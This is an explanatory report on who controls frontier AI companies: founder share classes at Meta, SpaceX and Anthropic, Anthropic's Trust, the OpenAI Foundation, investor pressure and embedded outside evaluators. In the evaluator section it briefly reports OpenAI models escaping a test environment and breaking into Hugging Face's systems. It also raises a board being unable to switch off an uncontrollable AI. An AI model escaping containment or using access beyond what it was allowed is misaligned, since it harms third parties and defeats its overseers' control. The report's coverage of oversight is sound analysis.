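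If a company insists on unequal voting rights, the Council wants them to end within seven years of listing unless each class of shareholders, voting separately, agrees to extend them. Separate votes prevent founders from using their extra votes to renew their own privileges. A time limit helps because investors may trust a founder with a young company but cannot know how that person will behave decades later. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, also lists such "sunset" clauses among the safeguards for ordinary shareholders.

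Other clauses take effect when the founders' stake falls below a set level. Jenkins (2025) reports that 120 companies have adopted clauses of this kind, and that experts generally consider these and time limits the most effective. Founders can delay an ownership-based clause by refusing to sell shares, but they cannot delay a time limit. Some time limits are very long, however. Jenkins mentions 28 companies whose limits range from eight to 50 years.

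Open MIC urged investors to press AI companies before they listed, while the companies were still writing their rules and needed buyers for their shares. Once a company has listed, its founders can usually veto any change to their special votes. Open MIC warned against leaving AI to "founder kings" who answer to neither investors nor the public. Anthropic's founders nevertheless kept their majority of the general votes when the company listed six months later.

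Evidence from other companies gives the campaign only limited support. Adams and Ferreira found that the proportion of American companies listing with unequal voting rights rose from about 10 percent in 2000 to about 35 percent in 2025. They found no sign that chief executives at these companies stay in office longer than others, and they consider the research on how unequal voting rights affect a company's value inconclusive. Their own evidence is descriptive, so it does not show what effects unequal voting rights have.

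Unequal voting rights may even make it easier to replace a founder. A founder who knows more than a buyer about a company's prospects may demand too high a price for a controlling stake, causing a better owner to give up. If a small block of shares carries control, the buyer needs to purchase fewer shares and the two sides have less to disagree about. But this works only if the founder is willing to sell. Adams and Ferreira accept that any arrangement that protects founders with good judgment will also protect those who are mistaken.

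### Dismissing a board for being cautious

Investors who have the power to dismiss a board for being reckless can also use it to dismiss a board for being cautious. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* describes how Microsoft and venture funds pressed for Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023. They had no vote on the matter. If they could have replaced the directors, they could have reversed his firing without the employees' threat to leave.

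Fried and Reiter argue that a large majority of shareholders would be unlikely to remove directors who were protecting humanity from a real danger, and that fear of public criticism or government action might restrain those who wanted to. This assumes that shareholders can recognize the danger. Directors often have to decide whether to delay a model before anyone can prove it is unsafe, and shareholders who stand to lose money may honestly think the board is being unreasonable.

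Companies can reduce the problem by separating the power to remove directors from the power to choose their successors. At OpenAI, holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months, but the Foundation appoints the replacements. Fried and Reiter think the power therefore has little practical effect. Yet it lets investors remove an incompetent director without letting them install a more compliant one.

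The objection is also weaker where a founder can already dismiss cautious directors. Musk can do this at SpaceX through his Class B shares, and equal votes per share would at least make him persuade some other shareholders first. At OpenAI, giving investors more votes would take power from a foundation whose safety committee can stop a release whatever it costs investors.

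## The case that neither investors nor founders are a sufficient check

Investors and founders both get richer when their company succeeds, and both face the same competitors. People who hold the third view therefore think that whether investors or founders hold the votes matters less than the other two camps suppose. Whoever is in charge will find it costly to hold back a profitable model while competitors release theirs. On this view, an effective check has to come from people outside the company who gain nothing from its growth and who preferably also have authority over its rivals.

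The argument is harder to make about foundations and trusts, because companies set them up to be independent of financial incentives. But the OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of the business it oversees, so it too gains when the business grows. Although Anthropic's trustees own no shares, they still have a reason to want the company to keep up, because they would have little influence over AI if it fell behind.

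### Two directors who lost faith in self-governance

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley came to this view after trying to oversee OpenAI as members of its nonprofit board, which McCauley joined in 2018 and Toner in 2021. The board controlled the business and had no duty to increase investors' profits. In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) recalled being "cautiously optimistic" that this arrangement could be a blueprint for responsible AI development. Both voted to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 and left the board after he returned.

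They concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments must regulate. They argued that if any company could have governed itself safely, it was OpenAI. Directors who answer to shareholders or to a founder would presumably give in to that pressure sooner. In a passage that TIME quotes, they applauded companies' voluntary efforts but predicted that, without external oversight, self-regulation "will end up unenforceable".

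One episode is limited evidence for this conclusion. Fried and Reiter drew nearly the opposite lesson from it, that directors should answer to people with money at risk. OpenAI may also have been a poor test, since its board did not control the staff and computing power the company needed. But every frontier AI company depends on staff and computing power, and nobody has yet designed a board that can do without them.

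Toner has since widened the argument. In 2024 she told senators that companies had ignored safety concerns to release products sooner, and that they could not fully consider the public's interests if they alone decided on safety measures, according to The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years*. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reported that when an interviewer asked her in November 2026 whether she would vote to dismiss Altman again, she answered "of course" but added that people are in a bad position if their hopes depend on one person being trustworthy.

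### Companies that choose their own rules

Gill Whitehead, a fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, argued in 2026, before SpaceX and Anthropic listed, that AI companies have removed many of the usual restraints on executives just as the technology has become more dangerous. Founders have kept a majority of the votes, and SpaceX planned to use an exemption that lets a controlled company operate without an independent board or pay committee.

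Founders can also choose which state's law governs their company. A Delaware court voided Musk's pay package at Tesla because it considered the board not independent enough. The ruling was overturned, but Musk moved SpaceX's incorporation to Texas, which has a business court friendlier to directors. American states and stock exchanges compete for very large listings, and Whitehead says states do so by offering directors stronger legal protection. A shareholder whom the founder can outvote may have little recourse except a lawsuit, and this competition makes lawsuits harder to win.

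Whitehead is no more confident in the hybrid structures. Many of the same people sit on the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and its for-profit company, and many joined after Altman's return, so she infers that power lies increasingly with him. At Anthropic, she noted, trustees served one-year terms and had to consult the chief executive about appointments, and a supermajority of shareholders could dissolve the Trust. She concluded that the founders, Amazon and Google had ultimate authority. Her conclusion overstates the power of Amazon and Google, whose shares carry no ordinary votes. Anthropic's general counsel told TIME in 2024 that those shares would not count toward the supermajority either.

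She wants governments to write AI rules with these corporate structures in mind, so that a founder's judgment is not the final safeguard. She also regrets the loss of conventional oversight, though one of her examples suggests that restoring it might not be enough. Most of the banks that failed in the global financial crisis had, on paper, met the criteria for good governance.

### The limits of corporate governance

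Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law professor who warned that Anthropic's founders and staff could unite against its trustees, had made a broader argument in the *Harvard Business Review* soon after Altman's return in 2023 (reviewed by Matteo Gatti in the law journal Jotwell). Tallarita points out that Microsoft had no formal say at OpenAI but could offer to hire Altman and his team, which amounted to buying the company without paying its shareholders. Employees can leave a company and do the same work elsewhere, free of the restrictions in its charter.

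Tallarita expects that a company whose charter fully prevented it from putting profit first would raise less money than competitors with vaguer promises, because investors want profits. Anthropic's fundraising shows that investors will tolerate a stated mission, but its charter does not forbid profit, so his prediction has not been properly tested.

Tallarita also draws on the economic theory of incomplete contracts. No contract can cover every future event, so in a company the law usually gives the board the right to decide when something unforeseen happens. That right is useful only if the decision can take effect, and Tallarita asks what happens "if the AI becomes uncontrollable". A board could vote to switch the system off but have no way to do it. He recommends legal controls like those on nuclear proliferation and biological hazards.

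A government might be no more able to switch off an uncontrollable system, so this part of the argument mainly shows that somebody has to act early. Tallarita's point about capital is a better reason to prefer governments, because a law can also bind the less careful companies where investors would otherwise move their money.

He thinks governance still has some use in the meantime. According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), he suggests outside scrutiny of boards' decisions, ways of making safety profitable, and directors who see the risks differently from the engineers. Gatti, like Fried and Reiter, thinks the rewards for serving the public don't compare with the rewards for profit. Companies could write precise social duties into their charters, but the lawyers who draft charters work for managers or investors.

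Legal advisers on Anthropic's Trust said that the company and large, long-standing groups of shareholders could sue the trustees. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* observes that shareholders might sue trustees who harmed the company, but presumably not trustees who allowed something unsafe but profitable.

### Competition between companies

Even a company with no investors to please would have trouble slowing down alone. Its customers could switch to a better model, and researchers who wanted to work on the most advanced systems could join a rival. If it needed more money, lenders and donors would wonder whether it still mattered. In an NPR interview that WBOI published as *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), Toner described the leading companies as "locked in a race". According to her, they all say they want to develop AI properly, but it is uncertain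 whether the public can trust them to do so with a competitor close behind.

One company's restraint also achieves less when others carry on. If five companies are each about to release a model with an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk is about 4.9 percent. If one company holds back, it alone bears the losses from waiting, and the risk falls only to about 3.9 percent. A rule that made all five wait until they had fixed their models would remove the risk without any company losing customers to the others.

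A rule that applied to every company would also make investors more willing to accept delay. In the earlier example, if rivals would take a tenth of the company's future profits during a three-month delay, shareholders would accept it only if it reduced the chance of disaster by about 12 percentage points. If every rival had to wait as well, a reduction of 2.4 points would be enough. So investors who resist delay at one company might reasonably support a law that delays every company.

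Daniel Colson, who runs the research group AI Policy Institute, told TIME that Anthropic's "overwhelming priority" is to keep up with the most advanced developers. He thought that if the company ran short of money, its board might have to choose between letting it collapse and compromising with a large technology company. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, testified that the incentives to release products quickly "apply to the entire industry", TechTarget reported.

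AI companies can show some restraint even when they compete. OpenAI delayed a model and paused training in September 2026 although its rivals had not promised to do the same, and a company with a clear lead can wait longer than one that is behind. Some investors also have less reason to want a race. An index fund that owns shares in several competitors, for example, gains little when one overtakes another.

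### Why employees may side with investors

Employees know more about a model than any shareholder does, but many of them are shareholders too, which weakens them as a check. OpenAI's staff had few chances to sell their shares before the board dismissed Altman. Afterwards, outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering valuing the company's equity at zero, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. Employees who wanted him back were therefore also protecting the value of their shares. Fear of losing their jobs doesn't make skilled AI developers cautious either, because rivals would hire them if a risky release went wrong.

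Staff who object may suffer for it. Witnesses warned a Senate committee that record valuations could make it harder for employees to speak up about safety, MLex reported. In October 2026, safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI claimed that others would now be afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI defended the dismissals by alleging a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Employees can still resign and warn the public, as Saunders and others have done, but they can then no longer see what the company does.

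### What outsiders can do that shareholders cannot

Shareholders normally see only what a company publishes. Since October 2026, six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, have worked inside Anthropic with roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. The company can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and legal advice, and METR may say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should own no shares in the company.

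METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Evaluators who work inside a company can also find problems earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A shareholder resolution at an annual meeting would usually come even later than those tests. But METR can only inform people who might stop a release, and has no power to stop one itself.

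Six companies, including Meta and xAI, signed a White House accord in September 2026 and pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The Associated Press reported that the accord also calls for a board committee. A shareholder proposal could not have forced Musk or Zuckerberg to make such a pledge. But the accord is voluntary, and the people who control a company can usually choose the directors who would sit on the committee.

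A state law requiring audits would not depend on a company's goodwill. It could cover every large developer that does business in the state and penalize those that refused, whoever held voting control. Branch (2026) argues for enforceable federal standards in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, noting that OpenAI chose to run the July test without the usual safeguards.

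Governments have already done things that no minority shareholder could. In June 2026 the Trump administration withdrew public access to Fable, then Anthropic's newest model, because of security fears, according to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staff member. Public bodies can also demand testimony. The New York City Council's speaker said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to testify before it in October only after it threatened to subpoena them. But Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reports that Musk's AI company stayed away even after a subpoena.

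### Slow regulators and dependent evaluators

People who would rather rely on boards or investors reply that outside checks often arrive late. Most states are wary of strict rules because they fear developers will go elsewhere, and countries have struggled to act together, according to Just Security's *The tragedy of AI governance*. When the American government did intervene, according to the Hyperdimensional essay, even officials did not know what standard a model had to meet. The administration dismissed the new head of its AI testing center within days of hiring him. A government with few experts may block safe models as well as dangerous ones.

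Companies also try to influence the rules. Altman went to Washington in June 2026 to argue against requiring government approval for new models, although he also asked Congress to spend more on testing, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). The industry paid for campaigns against candidates who favored regulation, but Toner thought the spending had not been very effective in the November elections. Voluntary measures may weaken support for binding ones because they can make companies look accountable when they are not, as Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* warns.

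Evaluators depend for access on the companies they examine. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other assessors on November 16. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold some information from Apollo and choose which employees Apollo talks to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but Mowshowitz's more sympathetic *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) also criticized the agreements. It welcomed the choice of assessors but said that the terms fell short of Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

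Time and staff are limited too. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

For these reasons, an article in Lawfare argues that companies should better protect their internal overseers from the profit motive rather than remove them. Internal control also affects how well outside checks work. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the same White House accord, but Anthropic gave METR wide access and freedom to publish, while OpenAI kept more control over what its assessors could see. No law required either choice, and a board that answered to different people might have chosen differently.

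## Who can outvote whom at the leading companies

A board of directors answers to whoever can replace it. Who has that power depends on how many votes each share carries and whether anyone has a separate right to choose directors. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have given their founders shares with ten votes each, so the founders' share of the votes is larger than their share of the ownership. Anthropic and OpenAI have separated control from ownership more thoroughly.

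### Ten votes a share

Suppose that a founder owns a fraction a of a company's shares and that each of these carries k votes, while everyone else's shares carry one. The founder then casts this fraction of all the votes:

ka / (ka + 1 − a)

If a founder owns a fraction a of the company in shares with k votes each, and all other shares have one vote each, the founder has ka votes for every 1 − a held by everybody else. The founder has half the votes when a is 1/(k + 1). With ten votes a share, that is one eleventh of the company, or 9.1 percent. In practice a little less is enough, because some shareholders never vote. If only 80 percent of the other shares were voted, the founder would need 7.4 percent.

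Mark Zuckerberg owns about 14 percent of Meta and casts about 61 percent of its votes, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The formula gives 61.9 percent for a 14 percent stake and 61.1 percent for a 13.6 percent stake, so rounding could explain the gap. Because he casts a majority of the votes, Zuckerberg wins even if every other shareholder votes against him. If every Meta share carried one vote, his opponents could beat him with about 58 percent of the other shares.

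| Company | Share classes | Founders' votes | What ends the special votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Class A, one vote; Class B, ten; Class C, none | A majority, held jointly by Larry Page and Sergey Brin (May 2026) | Sale of the ten-vote shares; no time limit |
| Meta | Class A, one vote; Class B, ten; a non-voting Class C is planned but on hold | Zuckerberg, about 61% (November 2026) | Sale of the ten-vote shares; no time limit |
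| SpaceX | Class A, one vote; Class B, ten | Elon Musk, 85.1% (before the June 2026 listing) | Class B holders elect 51% of directors as long as one Class B share exists |

A founder with ten-vote shares can control a company while owning a minority of it, but can lose control by selling too many of them, because the shares normally become one-vote shares when somebody else buys them. Zuckerberg could sell about a third of his stake in Meta before losing his guaranteed majority of the votes. If he sold half, he would cast about 43 percent of them.

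In October 2026, Meta's board approved a way around this limit. Every shareholder would receive one new non-voting Class C share for each share they held. Zuckerberg could then keep his ten-vote shares and sell his Class C shares. If he sold all the Class C shares, his economic stake would halve to 7 percent, but he would still cast about 61 percent of the votes. Fakti's *Meta Blocks Zuckerberg’s Billion-Dollar Scheme* reported that he could sell a fifth of his Class C shares at once and the rest only under restrictions, and that an estimate in lawsuits against the plan valued that fifth at nearly $24 billion.

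Meta says it wants more flexibility to pay for AI. *Meta-Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investment site, also points to a proposed one-off California tax on billionaires, which voters rejected in November. Zuckerberg had threatened to leave the state over the tax.

The outside shareholders could not have voted the plan down, but ten lawsuits have held it up. The lawsuits are about Zuckerberg's control rather than safety, and one complaint is that Meta did not make the plan depend on approval by a majority of independent shareholders. Meta has agreed not to issue the shares while the case continues, with a trial due in April 2027. The pause also delays a $60 billion share sale meant to help fund Meta's AI investments, according to CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit*.

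Meta dropped a similar plan in 2017 after a legal challenge. A deal lawyer writing in Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) expects Meta to do better this time than the internet company Cloudflare, because Zuckerberg's votes are already in Meta's charter. Cloudflare's founders are in the same Delaware court because they tried to add special votes long after the company listed.

Alphabet has had non-voting shares since 2014. These reduce the stake founders need for control, because the formula applies only to voting shares. If half of a company's shares carry no votes, a founder can hold half the votes with ten-vote shares worth 4.5 percent of the company. Unlike Meta's founder, neither of Alphabet's founders has a majority alone, so each needs the other to be sure of winning a vote.

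### Musk's protection from dismissal

Musk has far more votes at SpaceX than he needs for a majority. Adams and Ferreira estimate that he owns about 42 percent of the company, which would give him 88 percent of the votes if all his shares carried ten votes and everyone else's carried one. His reported share of the votes is slightly lower, at 85.1 percent, probably because he holds some one-vote shares or other people hold some ten-vote shares. The one-vote shares that SpaceX sold to the public in June can only have reduced his majority slightly.

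A founder with a majority of the votes can usually keep his job by choosing sympathetic directors. Musk has additional protection because only holders of Class B shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman, according to Open MIC, which cites Reuters.

His job therefore depends on his share of the Class B stock, and he could keep the job even after losing his majority of the total vote. Suppose he sold most of his stake but kept Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, worth 5 percent of the company, and nobody else held Class B shares. He would cast about a third of the votes and could lose a contested vote on a merger, but he would still elect most of the directors, and nobody else could dismiss him.

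### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's founders had no extra votes until the company prepared to list. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* first reported in August 2026 that they might receive some. In September, Anthropic asked shareholders to approve a voting structure like the one at Palantir, a data analysis company, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO*. Legal 500's lawyer compared seven drafts of the prospectus and found no founder share in the first draft.

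The version that Anthropic made public in October, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits and assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share; together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
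| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On certain limited matters | No |

General votes include shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. The founders' Class F share always carries 50.1 percent of the total in these votes, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a summary of the final prospectus. The founders' number of votes therefore changes with the number of Class A shares. Class A had roughly 7.5 billion shares after the listing, so the founders' share carried about 7.53 billion votes.

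Each of the seven founders in Founder LLC has one vote on how to cast the Class F share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four can therefore direct all of its votes. Dario Amodei cannot do so alone, which distinguishes him from Musk and Zuckerberg. If no majority agrees, the share generally follows the split among Class A votes. Seven yes-or-no votes always produce a majority, so this rule would matter mainly if a founder abstained or left.

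The founders can keep this power while owning almost none of the company. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder can give away 98 percent of their shares and keep a say over the Class F vote. Each has about 240 million shares, so they would keep about 4.8 million. Three founders with that many each would own less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic and still control 50.1 percent of the general votes. If their shares instead carried ten votes each, they would need to own 9.1 percent of the company to cast half the votes.

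That example is extreme, but the founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Zuckerberg would lose his majority if he gave away that much of his ten-vote stock. The Class F share removes this reason for the founders to keep their stock, and it also lets them keep control after most of their own money is no longer at risk.

### What the founders own besides Class F

The founders can vote their Class A shares individually, however they cast the Class F share. Financial Express reported that after the listing, each had 3.2 percent of Class A and 1.6 percent of the total votes. These votes are part of the 49.9 percent that Class A carries and are in addition to the Class F share's 50.1 percent. If the Class F votes were divided equally, each founder would get about 7.2 percent of the total from that share.

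When all seven founders agree, they therefore cast about 61 percent of the votes, the same share as Zuckerberg at Meta. Four founders would still win with about 56 percent if the other three and everyone else opposed them.

The founders' seven holdings of 3.2 percent add up to 22 percent of Class A shares, but their economic stake in the whole company would be only about 10 percent, because billions of Class N shares also have a claim on profits. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. That implies a total of about 17 billion shares, of which the founders hold 1.7 billion.

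The count of 17 billion probably includes shares Anthropic has not yet issued, such as those promised to employees. The Business Times valued the issued shares alone at $968 billion, using the midpoint of a price range that Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) gives as $70 to $78. That implies about 13 billion shares and a founders' stake of 12 or 13 percent. The 22 percent figure is higher than the founders' actual stake, but their share of the votes is much larger than any of these percentages.

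### How the founders' share ends

The Class F share has no time limit. If there are fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it. A supermajority of the founders can also give it up sooner. The founders could keep their majority for decades, beyond the seven-year limit that the Council of Institutional Investors recommends.

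Class A holders would then elect the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. They could not replace those directors quickly, because the board would have three groups with staggered three-year terms. KSL reported that big American companies once used staggered boards to defend against hostile takeovers but have largely given them up this century. Anthropic has long worried that authoritarian or malicious people might gain control of AI. A staggered board would make a takeover harder, but it would also protect directors who had done a bad job.

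### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust's power over the board has grown with the company. In December 2023 it elected one of five directors, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. It can now elect four of seven, and together with the founders it chooses every director, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026).

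The Trust is meant to have five trustees, who choose their own successors, but in October 2026 it had four. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. If he is right, the trustees may resist commercial pressure well but still need others to tell them when a model is dangerous.

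Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, sees the Trust as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that the founders' role in selecting the first trustees could either preserve the mission or make the trustees less independent. He found no explicit requirement that a decision on releasing a dangerous model go to the board. The Trust has no authority over strategy or daily management, so a trustee who objected to a release would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

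Before the listing, Anthropic's charter required the company to warn the Trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the online forum LessWrong (loops, 2026). The warning gave the trustees time to act through their directors. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both of whom the Trust appears to have elected.

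An empty seat can leave the Trust without a board majority. One of its four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and it had not replaced him by early October. That left three Trust directors and three others: chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, and Yasmin Razavi of the venture fund Spark Capital. Financial Express named the same six directors around the time of the listing. The charter let the chief executive break a tie, so the Trust's directors could have lost a vote that the structure was meant to let them win. Anthropic may have changed the rule on ties when it rewrote its charter, but the trustees could restore their majority themselves by filling the seat.

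### Investors' lost power over the Trust

Before the listing, investors with voting preferred shares elected Razavi. The founders' share now decides her seat and two others, so outside investors no longer control a seat of their own. She also used to have some say over new shares, because issuing certain shares without her approval would trigger anti-dilution protections for existing holders.

Investors seem to have lost their power to alter the Trust by a large majority vote, the "kill switch" that Fried and Reiter also valued. The exact terms of that power were never public. loops found that the charter in force in early October let shareholders convert the Trust's special share only with the Trust's consent, and concluded that any power to dissolve the Trust must be in the Trust's unpublished agreement.

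According to Mowshowitz's reading of the October prospectus, the founders can now overrule the Trust if the employees join them. The employees' Class E shares carry votes only on a few protected matters, and presumably exist partly to make this possible. Public investors could not overrule the Trust without the founders, who can outvote them.

If the founders' share has ended, investors could take back the Trust's four seats, but only with the support of 85 percent of all Class A shares, according to The Business Times. Because that total includes shares whose owners do not vote, the attempt would fail if the owners of more than 15 percent did not vote, even if everyone else agreed. The founders, who now hold 22 percent of Class A, could also block it.

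The change weakens Fried and Reiter's case for Anthropic's structure, which relied on investors to restrain the trustees. Employees and founders have money at risk too, but they also run the company that the trustees are supposed to oversee. The new arrangement should reassure people who worry mainly about pressure from investors, but it gives those who worry about the founders' judgment more reason for concern, because the founders no longer need investors' help to get rid of an obstacle.

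### Exemptions for controlled companies

Nasdaq exempts controlled companies, in which one holder or group elects most of the directors, from some of its rules on independent directors. KSL reported that Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board. The company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, on the committee that nominates directors, so she helps select people who will oversee her and her brother.

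The effect is limited for now, since the Trust elects four directors and the founders could decide the other three elections anyway. Financial Express reported that Anthropic keeps only independent directors on its audit and pay committees. SpaceX planned to go further, with no independent board or pay committee.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation chooses all the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company. The foundation's 26 percent stake would be worth about $220 billion at the $852 billion valuation of OpenAI's last big funding round.

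Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that for the many Foundation directors who also sit on the company's board "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still preferred the current structure to earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mostly have given out grants.

OpenAI gives two of the Foundation's directors no vote on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board, so he can oppose a release without having voted for the business plan that depends on it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former trustee of Anthropic's Trust, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as an observer.

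OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release even when a model meets the company's safety thresholds, but releases do not require its approval. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for managing severe risks, an internal group assesses the model and recommends safeguards, and Sam Altman or somebody he designates decides whether it is safe enough. That decision stands unless the committee intervenes, so the committee's power depends on whether it learns of a problem in time and is willing to overrule the decision.

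Outsiders know much less about the rest of OpenAI's voting structure, because the company has not published a prospectus. They cannot see how many votes Microsoft, SoftBank and Amazon each have, what those investors can veto by contract, or how the latest funding round changed the Foundation's stake. Aprill said "it’s really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to disclose so little.

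OpenAI's structure may also change if it goes public. Anthropic added its founder share while it was drafting its prospectus, and OpenAI could create a similar share for Altman. As long as the Foundation appointed all the directors, such a share would mainly affect votes on mergers, charter changes and shareholder proposals. It would matter much more if OpenAI let shareholders elect some of the directors.

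### What founders have done with control

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows a founder-led company putting its own limits ahead of business. After Dario Amodei said no to the Pentagon, the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, a label it usually reserves for companies tied to hostile governments. In August a California judge called the government's action unlawful retaliation, but in September a divided appeals court upheld a separate designation. The Business Times noted that people who bought shares in November were buying into a dispute they had not voted on, and said the founders' control had made Amodei's refusal possible.

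Anthropic's founders were still running the company with ordinary shares at the time of the refusal, so it does not show that founders need special votes. The existing investors either could not stop them or did not want to. The Class F share would matter if a future board faced less patient shareholders, for example after the share price fell.

Zuckerberg's special votes made a difference when Meta decided against caution and long resisted shareholders who raised children's safety. No director had to fear losing a seat over it, and all ten shareholder proposals at Meta's 2026 meeting failed. With equal votes per share, the proposals would still have needed the support of 58 percent of the other shares if Zuckerberg opposed them, and they might well have failed. But directors who depended on other shareholders' votes might have settled sooner, before the cost reached up to $18 billion.

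Investors have not penalized companies for founder control. Lichtenberg reports that Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that technology companies that listed with unequal voting rights since 1980 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single share class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of the most promising companies can most easily demand extra votes, so the votes may have had nothing to do with the returns. Three years is also too short to capture a cost like Meta's settlement.

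Aswath Damodaran, a valuation specialist at New York University, called Anthropic's structure "deviously self-serving" and wanted a much larger discount on its shares. Anthropic still sold its shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. As long as investors compete to buy on these terms, the next company to list has little reason to offer them more votes.

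## Investor influence without votes at OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in November 2023, when the directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on a Friday. Microsoft offered jobs to him and all of OpenAI's staff, and by the following Tuesday the directors had agreed to take him back. In early 2026, some of Anthropic's investors wanted the company to settle a dispute with the Pentagon, but Anthropic kept the limits that had caused the dispute.

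Much of the inside evidence about OpenAI comes from a lawsuit that went to trial in 2026. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, accused it of betraying its nonprofit mission and Microsoft of helping. GeekWire, a technology news site, read more than 200 of the court documents. Musk's side chose these exhibits to support his claims, so they are incomplete, but many are messages executives wrote at the time. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026).

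### Microsoft's power before the crisis

In 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in return for a commercial license to its technology and the exclusive right to supply its cloud computing. The agreement also required investors' approval for "Major Decisions", including mergers, payments to partners and changes to the company's structure. Investors' say depended on how much they had contributed, and Microsoft had put in 85 percent of the money, so it could veto any of these decisions. It had no say over who ran the company, and the directors did not consult it before they dismissed Altman.

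The promise of more money gave Microsoft influence over daily business too. Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, testified that the goal employees cited most often in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told them that OpenAI had to reach it to secure Microsoft's next investment, of up to $10 billion. OpenAI hired more salespeople and expanded its business with other companies.

In January 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked Altman when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT and told him that sooner was better. Altman already hoped to start by the end of that month because OpenAI was short of computing capacity, so Nadella's message may have changed little. The revenue target is better evidence that an investor without votes can make a company more commercial, though it does not show that OpenAI cut back on safety work to meet it.

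A memo to Microsoft's board that month projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, GeekWire reported from the trial. OpenAI limited investors' profits, but Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, had written in 2019 that the limit was larger than 90 percent of public companies. She expected Microsoft to earn far more from selling cloud services to OpenAI, which the limit did not cover. Her view supports Gad Weiss's doubt that profit caps make large technology companies care less about money.

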